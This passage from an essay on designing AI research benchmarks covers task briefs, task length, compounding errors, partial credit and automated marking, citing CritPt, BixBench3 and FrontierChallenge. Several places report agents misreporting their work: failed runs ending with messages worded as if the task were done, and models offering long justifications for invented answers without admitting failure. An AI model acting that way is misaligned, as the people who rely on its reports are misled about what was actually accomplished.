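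This is only one task out of 100, and the designers acknowledge that errors may remain even though experts checked the whole set. Most of this task's faults would be easy to fix. The designers could write out the formulas, specify the disturbed square, add a tolerance and count the energy once, without making the physics easier.

### One subtask written three ways

The first subtask of the sample can become a closed question, a research task or an open-ended assignment, depending on the brief. A closed version might read:

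> On a 5 × 5 grid with *g* = 0.375, the average electric energy in the ground state is 10.973. What is the first derivative of the ground-state energy with respect to *g*?

The solver needs one formula, which Wu and Liu also use:

d*E*₀/d*g* = ⟨*H*ₑ⟩/*g* = 10.973/0.375 ≈ 29.26.

Here *E*₀ is the ground-state energy and ⟨*H*ₑ⟩ is the average electric energy. Someone who knows the formula can answer in seconds, and the marker only has to check one number. The question tests a piece of knowledge and supplies the 10.973, which took all the difficult work to find.

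A research version would ask the solver to do that work:

> As the coupling *g* increases, the ground state of a gauge theory can change abruptly. Small grids smooth out this change, but physicists can still locate where the energy responds most sharply. Consider a 5 × 5 grid of points with open edges and no particles or charges. The field *E* on each link is 0, 1 or 2. At every point, the total incoming field must equal the total outgoing field modulo 3. The energy is<br>
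> *H* = −*h* Σ (*U*₁*U*₂*U*₃†*U*₄† + conjugate) + *g* Σ (2 − 2 cos(2π*E*/3)),<br>
> where the first sum covers the small squares and the second covers the links. The numbers 1 to 4 label the links around a square in order, and *U* raises the field on a link by 1, with 2 returning to 0. Set *h* = 1. Find, to within 0.002, the value of *g* between 0.2 and 0.6 at which the second derivative of the total ground-state energy is most negative. Submit the number and your code.

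This brief doesn't mention tensor networks. The solver might calculate the ground state directly or use an approximation. It also has to decide how many values of *g* to try and how to tell a real minimum from numerical noise. The task writers can calculate the reference answer directly, but must first confirm that the curve has only one lowest point in the range.

The brief still reveals that the second derivative is a useful sign of the change. Without that clue, the answer wouldn't be unique, because other signs can point to slightly different values of *g* on a small grid. The brief could instead ask where the change occurs on an infinitely large grid, where valid approaches should agree. But Wu and Liu have already published an estimate of 0.375 for that case, which a model might remember. The small grid protects better against contamination, but it requires the brief to reveal part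 of the method.

An over-open version might be a single sentence:

> Investigate how gauge theories with three field values behave as the coupling changes, and report what you find.

One solver might look for abrupt changes, another might study how the field confines charges, and a third might compare the theory with one that has four field values. All three could do good work, but a grader could not use any reference answer to tell which was best.

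Some designers deliberately leave the brief this open. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents only what earlier research had established and left unresolved. In 70 of its 100 tasks, success doesn't depend on a measurable quantity, so the agent's work is judged on its rigor and consistency. This suits the paper's aim of identifying how agents fail. Ranking models with briefs this open, or writing briefs for unanswered questions, requires a different kind of marking, usually with a rubric.

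### What a precise brief leaves out

PRL-Bench acknowledges that its tasks provide more background than a researcher would normally have. This background is meant to make the objective clear and the answer unique, but it also makes the tasks less exploratory. For the same reason, the tasks don't ask models to test and reject false hypotheses, a central part of research, so they don't penalize a model that accepts everything it reads.

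In the claim-verification mode of *RSI-Atlas*, the agent receives a claim that an earlier method has a certain limitation and has to determine when the claim holds. Good evidence that it doesn't hold in the experiment counts as a valid result, so a task can test a doubtful claim and still have a definite outcome.

If an author plants an error in a task's definitions, the solver can't know what the question means. The author can instead attribute the doubtful claim to someone in the task, such as a colleague who left a note with the data. The definitions then remain reliable, and the solver has to check the colleague's claim against the evidence. The case counts in the outbreak example work similarly, because they are accurate but misleading.

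### A checklist for the brief

*ReSTI* (2026), an audit of a multiple-choice benchmark, treats each question as a contract that specifies the source data, the object, the time, the frame of reference, the quantity, the unit and the format of the answer. A brief for a research task needs most of these and several more:

- Explain why the result matters without mentioning the technique used in the source paper.
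- Define the quantity the solver has to find. If the field has more than one convention, include the formula.
- Specify the system's size, boundaries and starting state, and where and when to measure it.
- Give the unit and the answer format, and make clear whether the answer is a total or an average.
- Set a tolerance that accepts every valid method but excludes the most likely wrong answers.
- Remove any parameter that only one method uses, unless the task is meant to test that method.
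- If the method has to meet certain conditions, such as working on new cases, state them as requirements.
- State the limits on time, computing and web access.
- Ask specialists who haven't seen the answer to write down any assumptions they had to make. If their assumptions differ, add the intended one to the brief.
- Compare the brief with the marking scheme. The solver should know about every requirement that affects the score, and the same result shouldn't earn points more than once.

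## Setting the length of the task and the dependence between its steps

After specifying in the brief what the model has to find, the designer has to decide how much work it should take to reach the answer and how much each step should depend on earlier ones. Both choices affect the scores. Benchmark papers measure length in several units that can't be converted into one another.

### Measures of length

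A common measure of a task's length is the time an expert would need to complete it. METR, which evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its software tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this average measures a task's difficulty and doesn't predict how long an agent will run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. Someone who already knows the project would probably also need less time than METR's contractors, who start with little context.

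METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split up. A thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system is harder to split up, because each fix may reveal a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes.

The time a task takes an expert is an uneven guide to its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but it rose steadily outside that range. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Very long tasks are also hard to measure, and METR has warned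 since May 2026 that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Other measures use the agent's steps, its running time, or its tokens, which are the word fragments a model reads and writes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, distinguish the length a task requires from the length of an actual run, because repeated failures can turn a task that requires twenty operations into a run of eighty. In one run they describe, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account after the colleague, sent the question to someone else and spent the last 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run contained 98 actions, but only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent.

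Time, steps and tokens can give different measures of length even on identical tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models the same 46 command-line tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both took about 85 minutes per task, but DeepSeek used 321 steps and 14.5 million tokens, while Gemini used 148 steps and 3.6 million tokens.

Running time also depends on the software the agent has to run. In *BixBench3*, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) asked agents to repeat the analyses of published biology studies, one of which has 241 gigabytes of raw data. An agent can go hours without making a decision while a program processes that much data.

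The number of decisions that depend on earlier ones may be the most informative measure for a designer who wants to test coordination. GeneBench-Pro reports this number for its 129 genetics and medical problems. Each problem requires 3 to 13 dependent statistical decisions, and the benchmark's designers estimate that an expert would need 10 to 40 hours to solve it.

### What a time limit tests

Li and colleagues stopped each run after 90 minutes. Of the runs that didn't solve the task, 79% ran out of time while the agent was still working. Most weren't close to finishing, and each model's average score on these runs was between 0.10 and 0.35 out of 1. But a time limit cuts off a careful, slow agent as well as a lost one, so the ranking partly reflects speed, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. That speed depends partly on the servers that run the model, which have nothing to do with its planning.

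Koch and colleagues set looser limits, allowing 24 hours and 5,000 messages with no cap on tokens. The average attempt took 6.8 hours. Looser limits also make an evaluation more expensive. The average attempt cost $43, so the 260 runs in their evaluation cost about $11,000, and the most expensive attempt cost $525.

A generous time limit doesn't make a task long. In PaperBench, agents had up to 36 hours to replicate machine learning papers, but Koch and colleagues note that performance mostly leveled off after the first hour. Capping tokens or spending instead of time avoids penalizing models for slow servers, but it favors models that write less.

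Unless speed is part of what they want to measure, designers can run a few models with a loose time limit, see when the scores stop rising, and set the final limit somewhat later. They should also publish the share of runs that reach the limit, because a low score means something different if most agents ran out of time.

### How errors compound

Suppose that a task has *n* steps, that each step needs the one before, and that an agent gets each step right with probability *p*. The chance of completing the task is then *p*ⁿ. With twenty steps at 95% each,

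0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, raising the agent's reliability from 95% to 99% per step raises its chance of completing the task from 36% to 82%. A modest improvement per step can therefore produce a large improvement in scores on long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of the problems, whereas GPT-5 had scored below 5% when work began on the original GeneBench. If every problem needed ten dependent decisions, these scores would correspond to about 88% reliability per decision for the newer model and less than 74% for the older one. This is a rough illustration because the two versions contain different problems.

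The arrangement of the steps matters as well as their number. Take five subtasks worth equal points, and an agent with an 80% chance on each one it is in a position to attempt. If the subtasks are independent, its expected score is 80%. In a chain, it earns the points for the third subtask only if it has succeeded three times in a row, and so on, so its expected score is

(0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ + 0.8⁵) / 5 ≈ 0.54.

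| Arrangement | Expected score with partial credit | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|---|
| Independent subtasks | 80% | 33% |
| Each subtask needs the one before | 54% | 33% |

An equally capable agent can thus score 80%, 54% or 33%, depending on how the designer links and marks the subtasks.

This arithmetic assumes that every step is equally hard, that the number of steps is fixed, that mistakes don't cluster and that no mistake can be undone. The last assumption is too pessimistic. If the agent in the twenty-step example repaired half of its mistakes, its effective reliability would be 97.5% per step and it would complete the task 60% of the time. But mistakes may also cluster, because a false belief can spoil all the later work that depends on it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-horizon agents, treats independent compounding as a useful baseline rather than a confirmed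 law, and concludes that runs tend to go either well or badly wrong.

### How often agents repair their mistakes

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured clustering and repair in 2,518 agent runs on software engineering, computer use and scientific data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. In the software engineering and computer use runs, every step was also labeled correct or incorrect.

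Agents were much more likely to make a mistake right after another mistake. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Of the runs with at least one mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% and never noticed the first mistake in 38.5%.

Recovery from mistakes varied greatly between fields. Software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test or an error message often exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from the environment. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to feedback.

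A simple calculation shows how much recovery from mistakes could matter, even when task length stays the same. The software runs averaged 28 steps. With a 3% chance of a first mistake at each step, an agent would avoid mistakes in 43% of runs of that length. If it recovered in 72% of the others, it would succeed 84% of the time. If it recovered in only 19% of them, it would succeed 54% of the time.

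Research tasks may be closer to the second case. In the small sample of 102 scientific runs, agents tended both to miss their mistakes and to fail to fix them. A faulty statistical analysis usually produces a number rather than an error message. Visible errors seem less harmful. In *FrontierChallenge*, a benchmark of scientific workflows (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 94% of successful runs with the Claude Code harness had at least one tool error, compared with 81% of unsuccessful ones.

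*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) examines computer workflows of more than 60 steps. High-level mistakes in these workflows spread unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and in 60% of cases they surfaced only at the final step.

The evidence needed to catch a mistake is often available. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs, most of them by teams of agents. The median run first went wrong 18% of the way through. In 72% of runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

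Designers who want to test whether agents can correct themselves should therefore include evidence that can reveal earlier mistakes. In the outbreak example, the later case counts give a solver who has overestimated *R* a chance to notice the error. Without them, the solver could not recover, and the task would test only whether it avoided the error in the first place.

### One chain or several loosely linked parts

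A chain of dependent steps resembles real research, in which a bad early measurement can ruin everything that follows. But if an agent fails at the second of ten steps, its score doesn't show whether it could have done the last eight. Loosely linked subtasks, like those in PRL-Bench's sample task, give more information per run but test less coordination, because the agent seldom has to carry a result forward or revise an earlier one.

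BixBench3 falls between these designs. Each of its 20 tasks comes from a published biology paper and requires 4 to 14 output files, for a total of 138 across the benchmark. One file might contain counts of how often each gene was active in each sample. A second might use those counts to list the genes whose activity differs between groups, and a third might use that list to identify the biological processes involved. A program compares each file with the published version and passes it if the similarity score is at least 0.80. Koch and colleagues chose that threshold after experts judged whether sample files preserved the original scientific meaning.

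Across 13 models, 30% of the files made directly from raw data passed, compared with 44% of those at the second stage and 24% of those at the third stage or later. In a strict chain of equally hard steps, the pass rate would fall steadily. The second-stage files may have been easier to match, and an early file can miss the threshold but still be good enough for the next analysis. Koch and colleagues suggest that accumulated errors may explain the later drop, but differences in difficulty could also explain it.

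Models can fail BixBench3 tasks for reasons other than poor scientific reasoning. They averaged only 0.10 on tasks with more than 100 gigabytes of raw data, and Claude Opus 5 lost points on three tasks because it formatted some files incorrectly. Because the brief specifies the methods, the benchmark tests whether an agent can carry out a long plan but not whether it can devise one. The methods are specified because a valid alternative could produce files that don't match the published ones.

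The best model in August, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 48%. The leaderboard on Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026) page now includes newer models, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon leads with 52.3%.

scBench-Long leaves the method open and marks only the final conclusion. Diks, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *scBench-Long*, wrote 21 questions about five biological studies, on subjects such as melanoma and fatal COVID-19. Agents receive raw or nearly raw measurements from individual cells and must work out, for example, which immune cells are reacting to a tumor. They give their answers in a fixed vocabulary so that a program can mark them. Before including a question, the designers confirmed that they could reproduce its conclusion from the data the agent would receive.

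The best combination of model and harness in June, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, passed 16 of its 63 runs (25.4%). It passed at least one of three attempts on eight questions but all three on only two.

Final answers alone couldn't show where the other runs went wrong, so Diks and colleagues also had judge models score runs against rubrics of the key decisions that any sound analysis must get right. Passing runs averaged 75.9% on these rubrics, and failing runs still averaged 58.7%. Agents often identified the relevant cells and interactions but combined them into the wrong conclusion. One question concerned tumor cells attached to immune cells. The data showed which genetic programs were more active in the attached cells, but not whether contact had caused the difference. No agent passed this question, and many treated the association as causal.

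Diks and colleagues' company, LatchBio, explains failures differently for a sister benchmark on spatial biology. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* reports a best score of 11.1% on 24 questions and attributes the failures to compounding errors in individual analysis steps. Such errors probably explain some of the failures in scBench-Long too, since a run that gets 59% of the key decisions right gets many wrong. But an agent can also do the individual analyses well and then draw an unsupported conclusion. Multiplying the reliabilities of the steps doesn't account for this kind of failure unless the final inference counts as a step.

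Designers can keep a realistic chain of steps and also test some of the later steps separately with correct inputs. In the outbreak example, they could give the model the true value of *R* and ask it to finish the task. A model that fails the full task but passes this version probably went wrong while estimating *R*. CritPt's checkpoints serve a similar purpose. These runs should supplement the full task rather than replace it, because each correct input removes a decision the model would otherwise have to make.

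### Partial credit or all-or-nothing marking

FrontierChallenge reports both how much of the work an agent completed (partial credit) and how often it delivered everything the task required (all-or-nothing marking), and the two results are far apart.

Su and colleagues released 97 workflows in fields such as quantum chemistry, molecular simulation and life science. In one, the agent gets 18 microscope images of cells closing a wound and has to measure the gap in each image, calculate how much it closed after 12 and 24 hours, and compare the treated cells with the controls. It must submit a script, two tables, two plots and a report. A run passes only if it scores at least 99.9 out of 100. The threshold is just below 100 to allow for small variations when the team averages three scores from a judge model.

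GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Grok 4.6 in Claude Code tied for the best pass rate, 20.6%, although GPT-5.6 Sol's average score was 87.9. On the electrochemistry tasks, the highest average was 94.9, but no run passed. That group has only six tasks, and 85% of the failed submissions fell short on something the judge model assessed. A judge slightly stricter than a working chemist could produce the same pattern, so the zero pass rate doesn't prove that all the work was unusable.

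Complete delivery still matters to someone who hands work to an agent, particularly because the agent may not report that anything is missing. Among failed runs in Claude Code, 75.5% ended with a message worded as if the task were complete.

Partial credit is more useful when very few agents finish. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, each agent receives a broken project, such as a program that maps a robot's surroundings or detects extreme weather in climate data, and has to repair it. A program scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and combines the scores as

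*R* = Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ,

where *r*ₖ is the score on subtask *k* and *w*ₖ is its weight. This *R* is the task's reward and has nothing to do with the *R* in the outbreak example.

Ten of the 17 models never earned a perfect reward, so all-or-nothing marking would have tied them for last place, although their average rewards differed. Ninety runs earned rewards of at least 0.75 but below 0.95, compared with 50 that earned 0.95 or more. All-or-nothing marking would have scored those 90 runs the same as runs that accomplished nothing. Ranking the models by average reward also gave a somewhat different order from ranking them by all-or-nothing marking, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

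The threshold for counting a task as complete can also change the results. Li and colleagues count a task as solved if its reward is at least 0.95. The best model, Grok 4.5, solves 28.3% of tasks at that threshold and 19.6% at a threshold of 1.0, because four of its 13 successes were incomplete.

A partial-credit score depends on how the subtasks are weighted, and easy subtasks can inflate it. Li and colleagues give most of the weight to hidden, harder cases and little to the checks that agents can see. When each subtask depends on the one before it, even equal weights favor the early steps, because an agent loses all the points after failing the first of five subtasks but only a fifth after failing the last. Designers can weight the later steps more heavily, or they can publish each subtask's result and a diagram of the dependencies so that anyone can calculate both the average score and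 the complete-success rate from the same runs.

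## Outcomes checked by an exact answer or a program

Partial credit and all-or-nothing marking both require a way to decide whether work is correct. The cheapest and most repeatable way is to use a program, which can compare a final answer with a reference answer or run tests on the files an agent produced. CritPt, the physics benchmark with the ambiguous honeycomb question, compares answers, and Terminal-Bench-Science runs tests.

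### CritPt's example challenge

CritPt has 71 challenges in 11 areas of physics, from quantum computing to biophysics. According to Zhu and colleagues, they are about as hard as the warm-up exercises a professor might give a new graduate student. Each took more than 40 hours of expert work on average. CritPt also splits the challenges into 190 checkpoints, some of which are simplified versions of the full problem.

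One challenge and its answer are public. It concerns quantum computers, whose basic units, qubits, easily pick up errors. A code can spread the information of two "logical" qubits over four physical ones, so that checks reveal many of the errors and the user can discard the damaged results. The solver has to find the fidelity *F*, the probability that a result is right if it has passed the checks. *F* depends on *p*, the probability that a two-qubit gate (an operation on two qubits) goes wrong. A faulty gate produces one of 15 equally likely errors.

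The first two checkpoints use a circuit with two gates, each of which links a pair of qubits. Three of the 15 errors leave the pair unchanged and 12 spoil it, so a pair comes out right with probability 1 − 12*p*/15. Without any checks, the fidelity is therefore

*F* = (1 − 12*p*/15)².

The second checkpoint adds the checks. A spoiled pair ends up in one of three wrong states, each with probability 4*p*/15, and the checks miss the damage only if both pairs end up in the same wrong state. The probability of that is 3(4*p*/15)² = 16*p*²/75. Dividing it by the probability of passing the checks gives the share of accepted results that are wrong, so

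*F* = 1 − (16*p*²/75) / (1 − 8*p*/5 + 64*p*²/75).

If *p* is 1%, the checks raise the fidelity from 98.4% to 99.998%.

The full challenge has five gates and an extra qubit that helps expose errors. Each gate can either work or fail in one of 15 ways, which makes 16⁵, or about a million, combinations. An error at an early gate can also spread through the later ones. In practice, the solver has to write a program to track the errors. The answer is a fraction with powers of *p* up to the fifth in both the numerator and the denominator.

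### Answers that are hard to look up or guess

Zhu and colleagues required every answer to be "search-proof", meaning that a web search can't find it but a solver can work it out from public knowledge. Some problems alter a published result, some apply a known method to a new system, and others require an intermediate step that papers leave out. GPT-5 with a code interpreter scored 10.6% on the challenges, and adding web search raised its score only to 12.6%. The small gain is consistent with search-proof answers, but a model that searches badly would also gain little.

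The answers also had to be "guess-resistant". Many physics problems have answers such as 0, 1/2 or π regardless of the details, so a model can often guess a likely value without deriving it. CritPt therefore asks for answers that depend on the details, such as long decimals, large integers and complicated formulas. In the example challenge, it would have been easy to guess how the error rate shrinks as *p* gets small. The brief calls the circuit "fault-tolerant", and a specialist would know from this term that the error rate shrinks as *p*², but the term doesn't help with the full formula.

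A random guess at a four-option question succeeds one time in four, and a guess at a yes-or-no question succeeds half the time. When CritPt's writers needed yes-or-no questions, they asked several related ones and gave credit only if all the answers were right. With five such questions, the chance of guessing them all is

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 3%.

This assumes that the guesses are independent. If all five answers follow from one fact, such as whether a material conducts electricity, a model that guesses the fact gets everything right half the time. The questions need to be related enough to test understanding, but a solver shouldn't be able to deduce all the answers from one of them.

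Tasks that ask for a list need a different defense, because an agent can improve its odds by naming everything it can think of. ARIA's invented worlds have this weakness because they don't penalize false rules. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, describes a stricter rule for a test in which agents diagnose computer system failures. An agent that misses any true cause scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of its listed causes that are true, so an agent that names all three true causes and two false ones scores 3/5.

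### Marking numbers, formulas and functions

In the original CritPt procedure, the model first solves the problem in ordinary text and mathematics, then copies its final answer into a short Python function with a gap for the result. Zhu and colleagues separated these steps so that the required format wouldn't interfere with the reasoning. The marking program extracts the function and runs it in isolation, usually for at most 30 seconds. The next step depends on the type of answer.

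**Numbers** have to fall within a tolerance set by an expert. Suppose the first checkpoint required the fidelity at *p* = 0.05. The right answer is (1 − 0.04)² = 0.9216. A solver who forgot that three of the errors are harmless would get (1 − 0.05)² = 0.9025. A tolerance of 0.001 would reject this mistake, but 0.02 would accept it. At *p* = 0.001, the right and wrong answers differ by only 0.0004, so even the tighter tolerance would accept both.

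**Formulas** can look different and still be equal. The program uses SymPy, a library for algebra, to test whether two formulas are equivalent. If a model answers the first checkpoint with 1 − 8*p*/5 + 16*p*²/25, the program can subtract the reference formula and simplify:

1 − 8*p*/5 + 16*p*²/25 − (1 − 12*p*/15)² = 0.

The answer is correct. A model that left out the last term would fail, even though the shorter formula is accurate to within 0.0001 at *p* = 0.01. If an approximation is good enough, the brief should ask for a number instead.

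Simplification can also fail to show that two equal formulas match, particularly when they are long. Zhu and colleagues wrote extra routines for some expressions. When a formula was too complicated or could take too many forms, they asked for a function instead.

**Functions** have to return the right values on a set of test cases. The outbreak formula, *z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*), suits this kind of marking because ordinary algebra can't isolate *z*. The model could submit a program that takes *R* and returns the final share of people infected. Suppose it instead submits the approximation *z* ≈ 2(*R* − 1)/*R*², which works only when *R* is slightly above 1:

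| *R* | Correct share | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 0.039 | 0.038 |
| 2 | 0.797 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −4 |

With a tolerance of 0.001, the approximation would pass if only the first case were tested, since the unrounded values differ by about 0.0005. It fails the second case, and in the third it gives a negative share of people. Test cases should therefore cover the whole range in which the answer is supposed to hold, including its edges.

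CritPt gives credit for an answer with several parts only if every part is right. In one challenge, for example, a model must get all 11 coefficients of a formula from quantum gravity right.

Strict formats can also reject correct answers. Artificial Analysis limits this risk in a data analysis benchmark by combining an exact check with a judge model. An answer passes if its number matches the reference at the requested precision, even if the judge model marks it wrong. Otherwise, the judge model's grade determines the result.

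The marking program can also leak private answers. If developers could submit one CritPt answer at a time, they could keep changing it until it passed. The server therefore accepts only complete sets of 70 answers, returns only the overall score and limits each account to ten submissions a day. Someone could still change one answer at a time and watch the overall score, but the daily limit makes this slow.

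### Scores on challenges and checkpoints

In the first evaluation, in 2025, GPT-5 had the highest scores. The models attempted the checkpoints in order, once with only their own earlier answers to build on and once with the correct answers supplied:

| GPT-5's tools | Challenges | Checkpoints, own earlier answers | Checkpoints, correct earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
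| Code interpreter | 10.6% | 20.0% | 23.9% |
| Code interpreter and web search | 12.6% | 21.4% | 24.5% |

The smaller problems were easier, but supplying the correct earlier answers added less than five percentage points. Mistakes carried over from earlier checkpoints therefore explain only a small part of the failures. Most checkpoints were too hard for GPT-5 even when it had the correct earlier answers.

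Scores on the full challenges later rose quickly. Artificial Analysis tested newer models on the original questions without tools. The Decoder reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 9.1%, and VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.2 later led with 11.5%. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro had the best score, 30.6%. In November, Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* listed Claude Fable 5.2 first with 35.7%.

These figures probably understate what the models can do. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol's leaderboard score as 32%. In the audit by Ansari and colleagues, who include Sous, the same model scored 82.6% on 56 of the challenges before any repairs. Even if it had failed every other challenge, it would have scored about 66% on the full set. Repairing the questions added only about five points, so most of the gap must have other causes, such as the reference answers, the marking or the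 conditions of the runs. After the repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94.4% of the remaining challenges at least once in four attempts.

The problem extends beyond CritPt. Physicists reviewed 250 answers marked wrong across the six benchmarks in the audit and found only 12 genuine physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026).

### What CritPt v2 changed

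A second version of CritPt has since corrected errors, typos and underspecified questions, with help from physicists outside the original team, and made the marking program more robust. Artificial Analysis regraded every model in November 2026.

Artificial Analysis also runs the new version differently. Models now work in a harness with a code interpreter but no internet access, and they have up to 50 turns to submit an answer. When the new version came out, seven leading models solved the same 30 of the 70 problems in all five attempts, so each scored at least 43%, more than the best model scores on the original set. The questions and the tools changed together, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the corrections.

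Artificial Analysis now leaves those 30 problems out of its main index and counts only the other 40. This delays saturation, but it is also likely to raise the proportion of problems with wrong reference answers, if any remain. Models that solve such a problem correctly are marked wrong, so the problem appears hard and stays in the index.

### A higher score from the same model

A program grades only what a model submits, and the harness can greatly affect that submission. *physics-intern* (2026), from the AI company Hugging Face, describes a harness that divides a physics problem among nine roles, all played by the same model. A planner sets the strategy and lists sanity checks that the answer must pass. Other roles derive results or write code, a reviewer tries to refute each result, and a critic periodically looks for contradictions across the whole work.

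The team first tried CritPt's example challenge with Gemini 3 Flash. Answering in a single pass, the model solved it in two of 40 runs. In most of the other runs, it answered that *F* = 1, which would mean that noisy gates never cause an undetected error. In one run, it gave a formula that makes *F* = 25 when *p* = 0, although a probability can't exceed 1. With the harness, the model solved the problem in all 20 runs.

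On the full benchmark, scores rose for all three models the team tested:

| Model | Without the harness | With physics-intern |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.6% | 15.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 8.0% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7% | 31.4% |

The models didn't change, so the improvement came from how the harness used them. But the harness could run Python, and the leaderboard runs it was compared with had no tools. A code interpreter alone nearly doubled GPT-5's score on the challenges, and raised its successes on the example challenge from zero in five runs to four in five. Access to code may therefore explain much of the gain Hugging Face reports.

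The team's other experiments on the example challenge indicate roughly how much the specialized roles add. Generating many attempts and repeatedly combining them solved the problem 35% of the time, at about 20 times the cost of a single attempt. A simpler harness, in which one manager could write instructions for helpers and have them run code, reached 85%. The nine-role design could therefore add at most 15 percentage points on this problem, which the team considers easier than most of the benchmark.

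Kimi K2.6's low starting score reflected a limit on output length as well as the model's knowledge of physics. When Hugging Face ran the model without the harness, 56 of its 70 attempts reached the limit before giving an answer. The harness avoided this by splitting each problem into about 32 calls to the model, each with its own limit.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 31.4% with the harness, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 30.6% without one. The difference is less than one problem, since each problem is worth 1.4 points. Early tests suggested that OpenAI's recent models would gain less from the harness. A comparison of models should use the same harness for all of them, or at least report each model's score with and without it.

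### Running tests on an agent's work

Many research tasks produce results such as a cleaned dataset, a working simulation or a proof, rather than a number or a formula. Terminal-Bench-Science grades such results with tests written for each task. Its first release has 70 workflows that scientists contributed from their own research, including image reconstruction, sensor calibration and theorem proving. The agent works at a command line, and a task counts as solved only if every test passes.

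The organizers received 920 proposals and approved 464. Contributors turned 386 of these into full submissions, and the release included 70 of them. Scientists checked whether each task was valid and realistic, technical reviewers inspected the tests, and another reviewer did a final quality check.

When the benchmark came out in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 30.0%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 22.4%. The organizers left out tasks that leading systems could already solve easily, so the scores are useful for comparing models but don't mean that agents fail 70% of ordinary scientific computing jobs.

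The outbreak example could have three tests. The first checks that the agent has saved its answer in the right file. The second checks that the agent's estimate of the share of recorded infections is within three percentage points of the true 30%. The third checks that the agent has also saved an estimate of *R* between 1.9 and 2.1.

The third test could reject a valid solution that never saves an estimate of *R*. For example, a solver might compare the clinic's records with thousands of simulated outbreaks, pick the ones that match best and read the share directly from them. An estimate of *R* could still be a checkpoint if the brief mentions it, but it shouldn't decide whether the final answer passes.

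Bad work could pass the second test. A solver who missed the change in testing and then made an arithmetic mistake in the other direction might arrive at 29%. Running the submitted program on several new outbreaks with different true shares makes this less likely. A random guess between 0% and 100% has about a 6% chance of landing within three points of the answer, but only about a 0.02% chance of doing so three times in a row. But the solver then has to automate the whole analysis, including any judgment that came from reading the clinic's diary. This changes the task, so the brief has to state the requirement.

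If a solution must pass every test, each added test is another chance to reject valid work. Ten tests that each wrongly reject 1% of valid solutions would together reject almost 10%, if their mistakes were independent.

Test writers often discover such problems only after release. According to Artificial Analysis, version 4.1 of the general-purpose Terminal-Bench, from the same team, has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 but updated tests.

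### What the final answer hides

When only the final answer is checked, an agent whose work is correct except for a minus sign dropped in the last line gets the same zero as one that never understood the problem. On the second checkpoint of CritPt's example challenge, the expert who reviewed the models' work found that nearly all of them understood the general idea but most couldn't carry out the calculation, which can't be seen from the scores alone. Under Artificial Analysis' rules for CritPt v2, a model also scores zero if it runs out of turns or if its provider's safety filter blocks the answer.

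A correct final answer can also come from faulty reasoning. Two mistakes may cancel out, or a model may recognize the kind of answer the question calls for and invent a derivation to match. Checkpoints can expose some of these cases, and so can asking for the result under several conditions. Repeated runs help identify lucky successes. GPT-5 with both tools averaged 12.6% on the challenges but solved only 10.0% of them in at least four of five runs.

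Reading the model's reasoning isn't a reliable substitute for checking the answer. Zhu and colleagues' expert found that the strongest models' wrong answers were often well presented and plausible, with the error hidden in the algebra or an assumption. On the hardest part of the problem, models that couldn't solve it never reported the failure and instead gave long justifications for invented answers. An exact check rejects even the subtler mistakes, some of which a reader might have accepted.

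Exact checking also requires someone to decide in advance which result is worth calculating. Sous considers this choice the hardest part of physics. His example is Robert Laughlin, who in 1983 wanted to explain the strange behavior of electrons confined to a thin layer in a strong magnetic field. No one could directly calculate the motion of so many interacting electrons, so Laughlin guessed a formula for their collective state and later won a Nobel Prize for it. A program could check calculations based on that formula, but a task that specified them would reveal Laughlin's idea.

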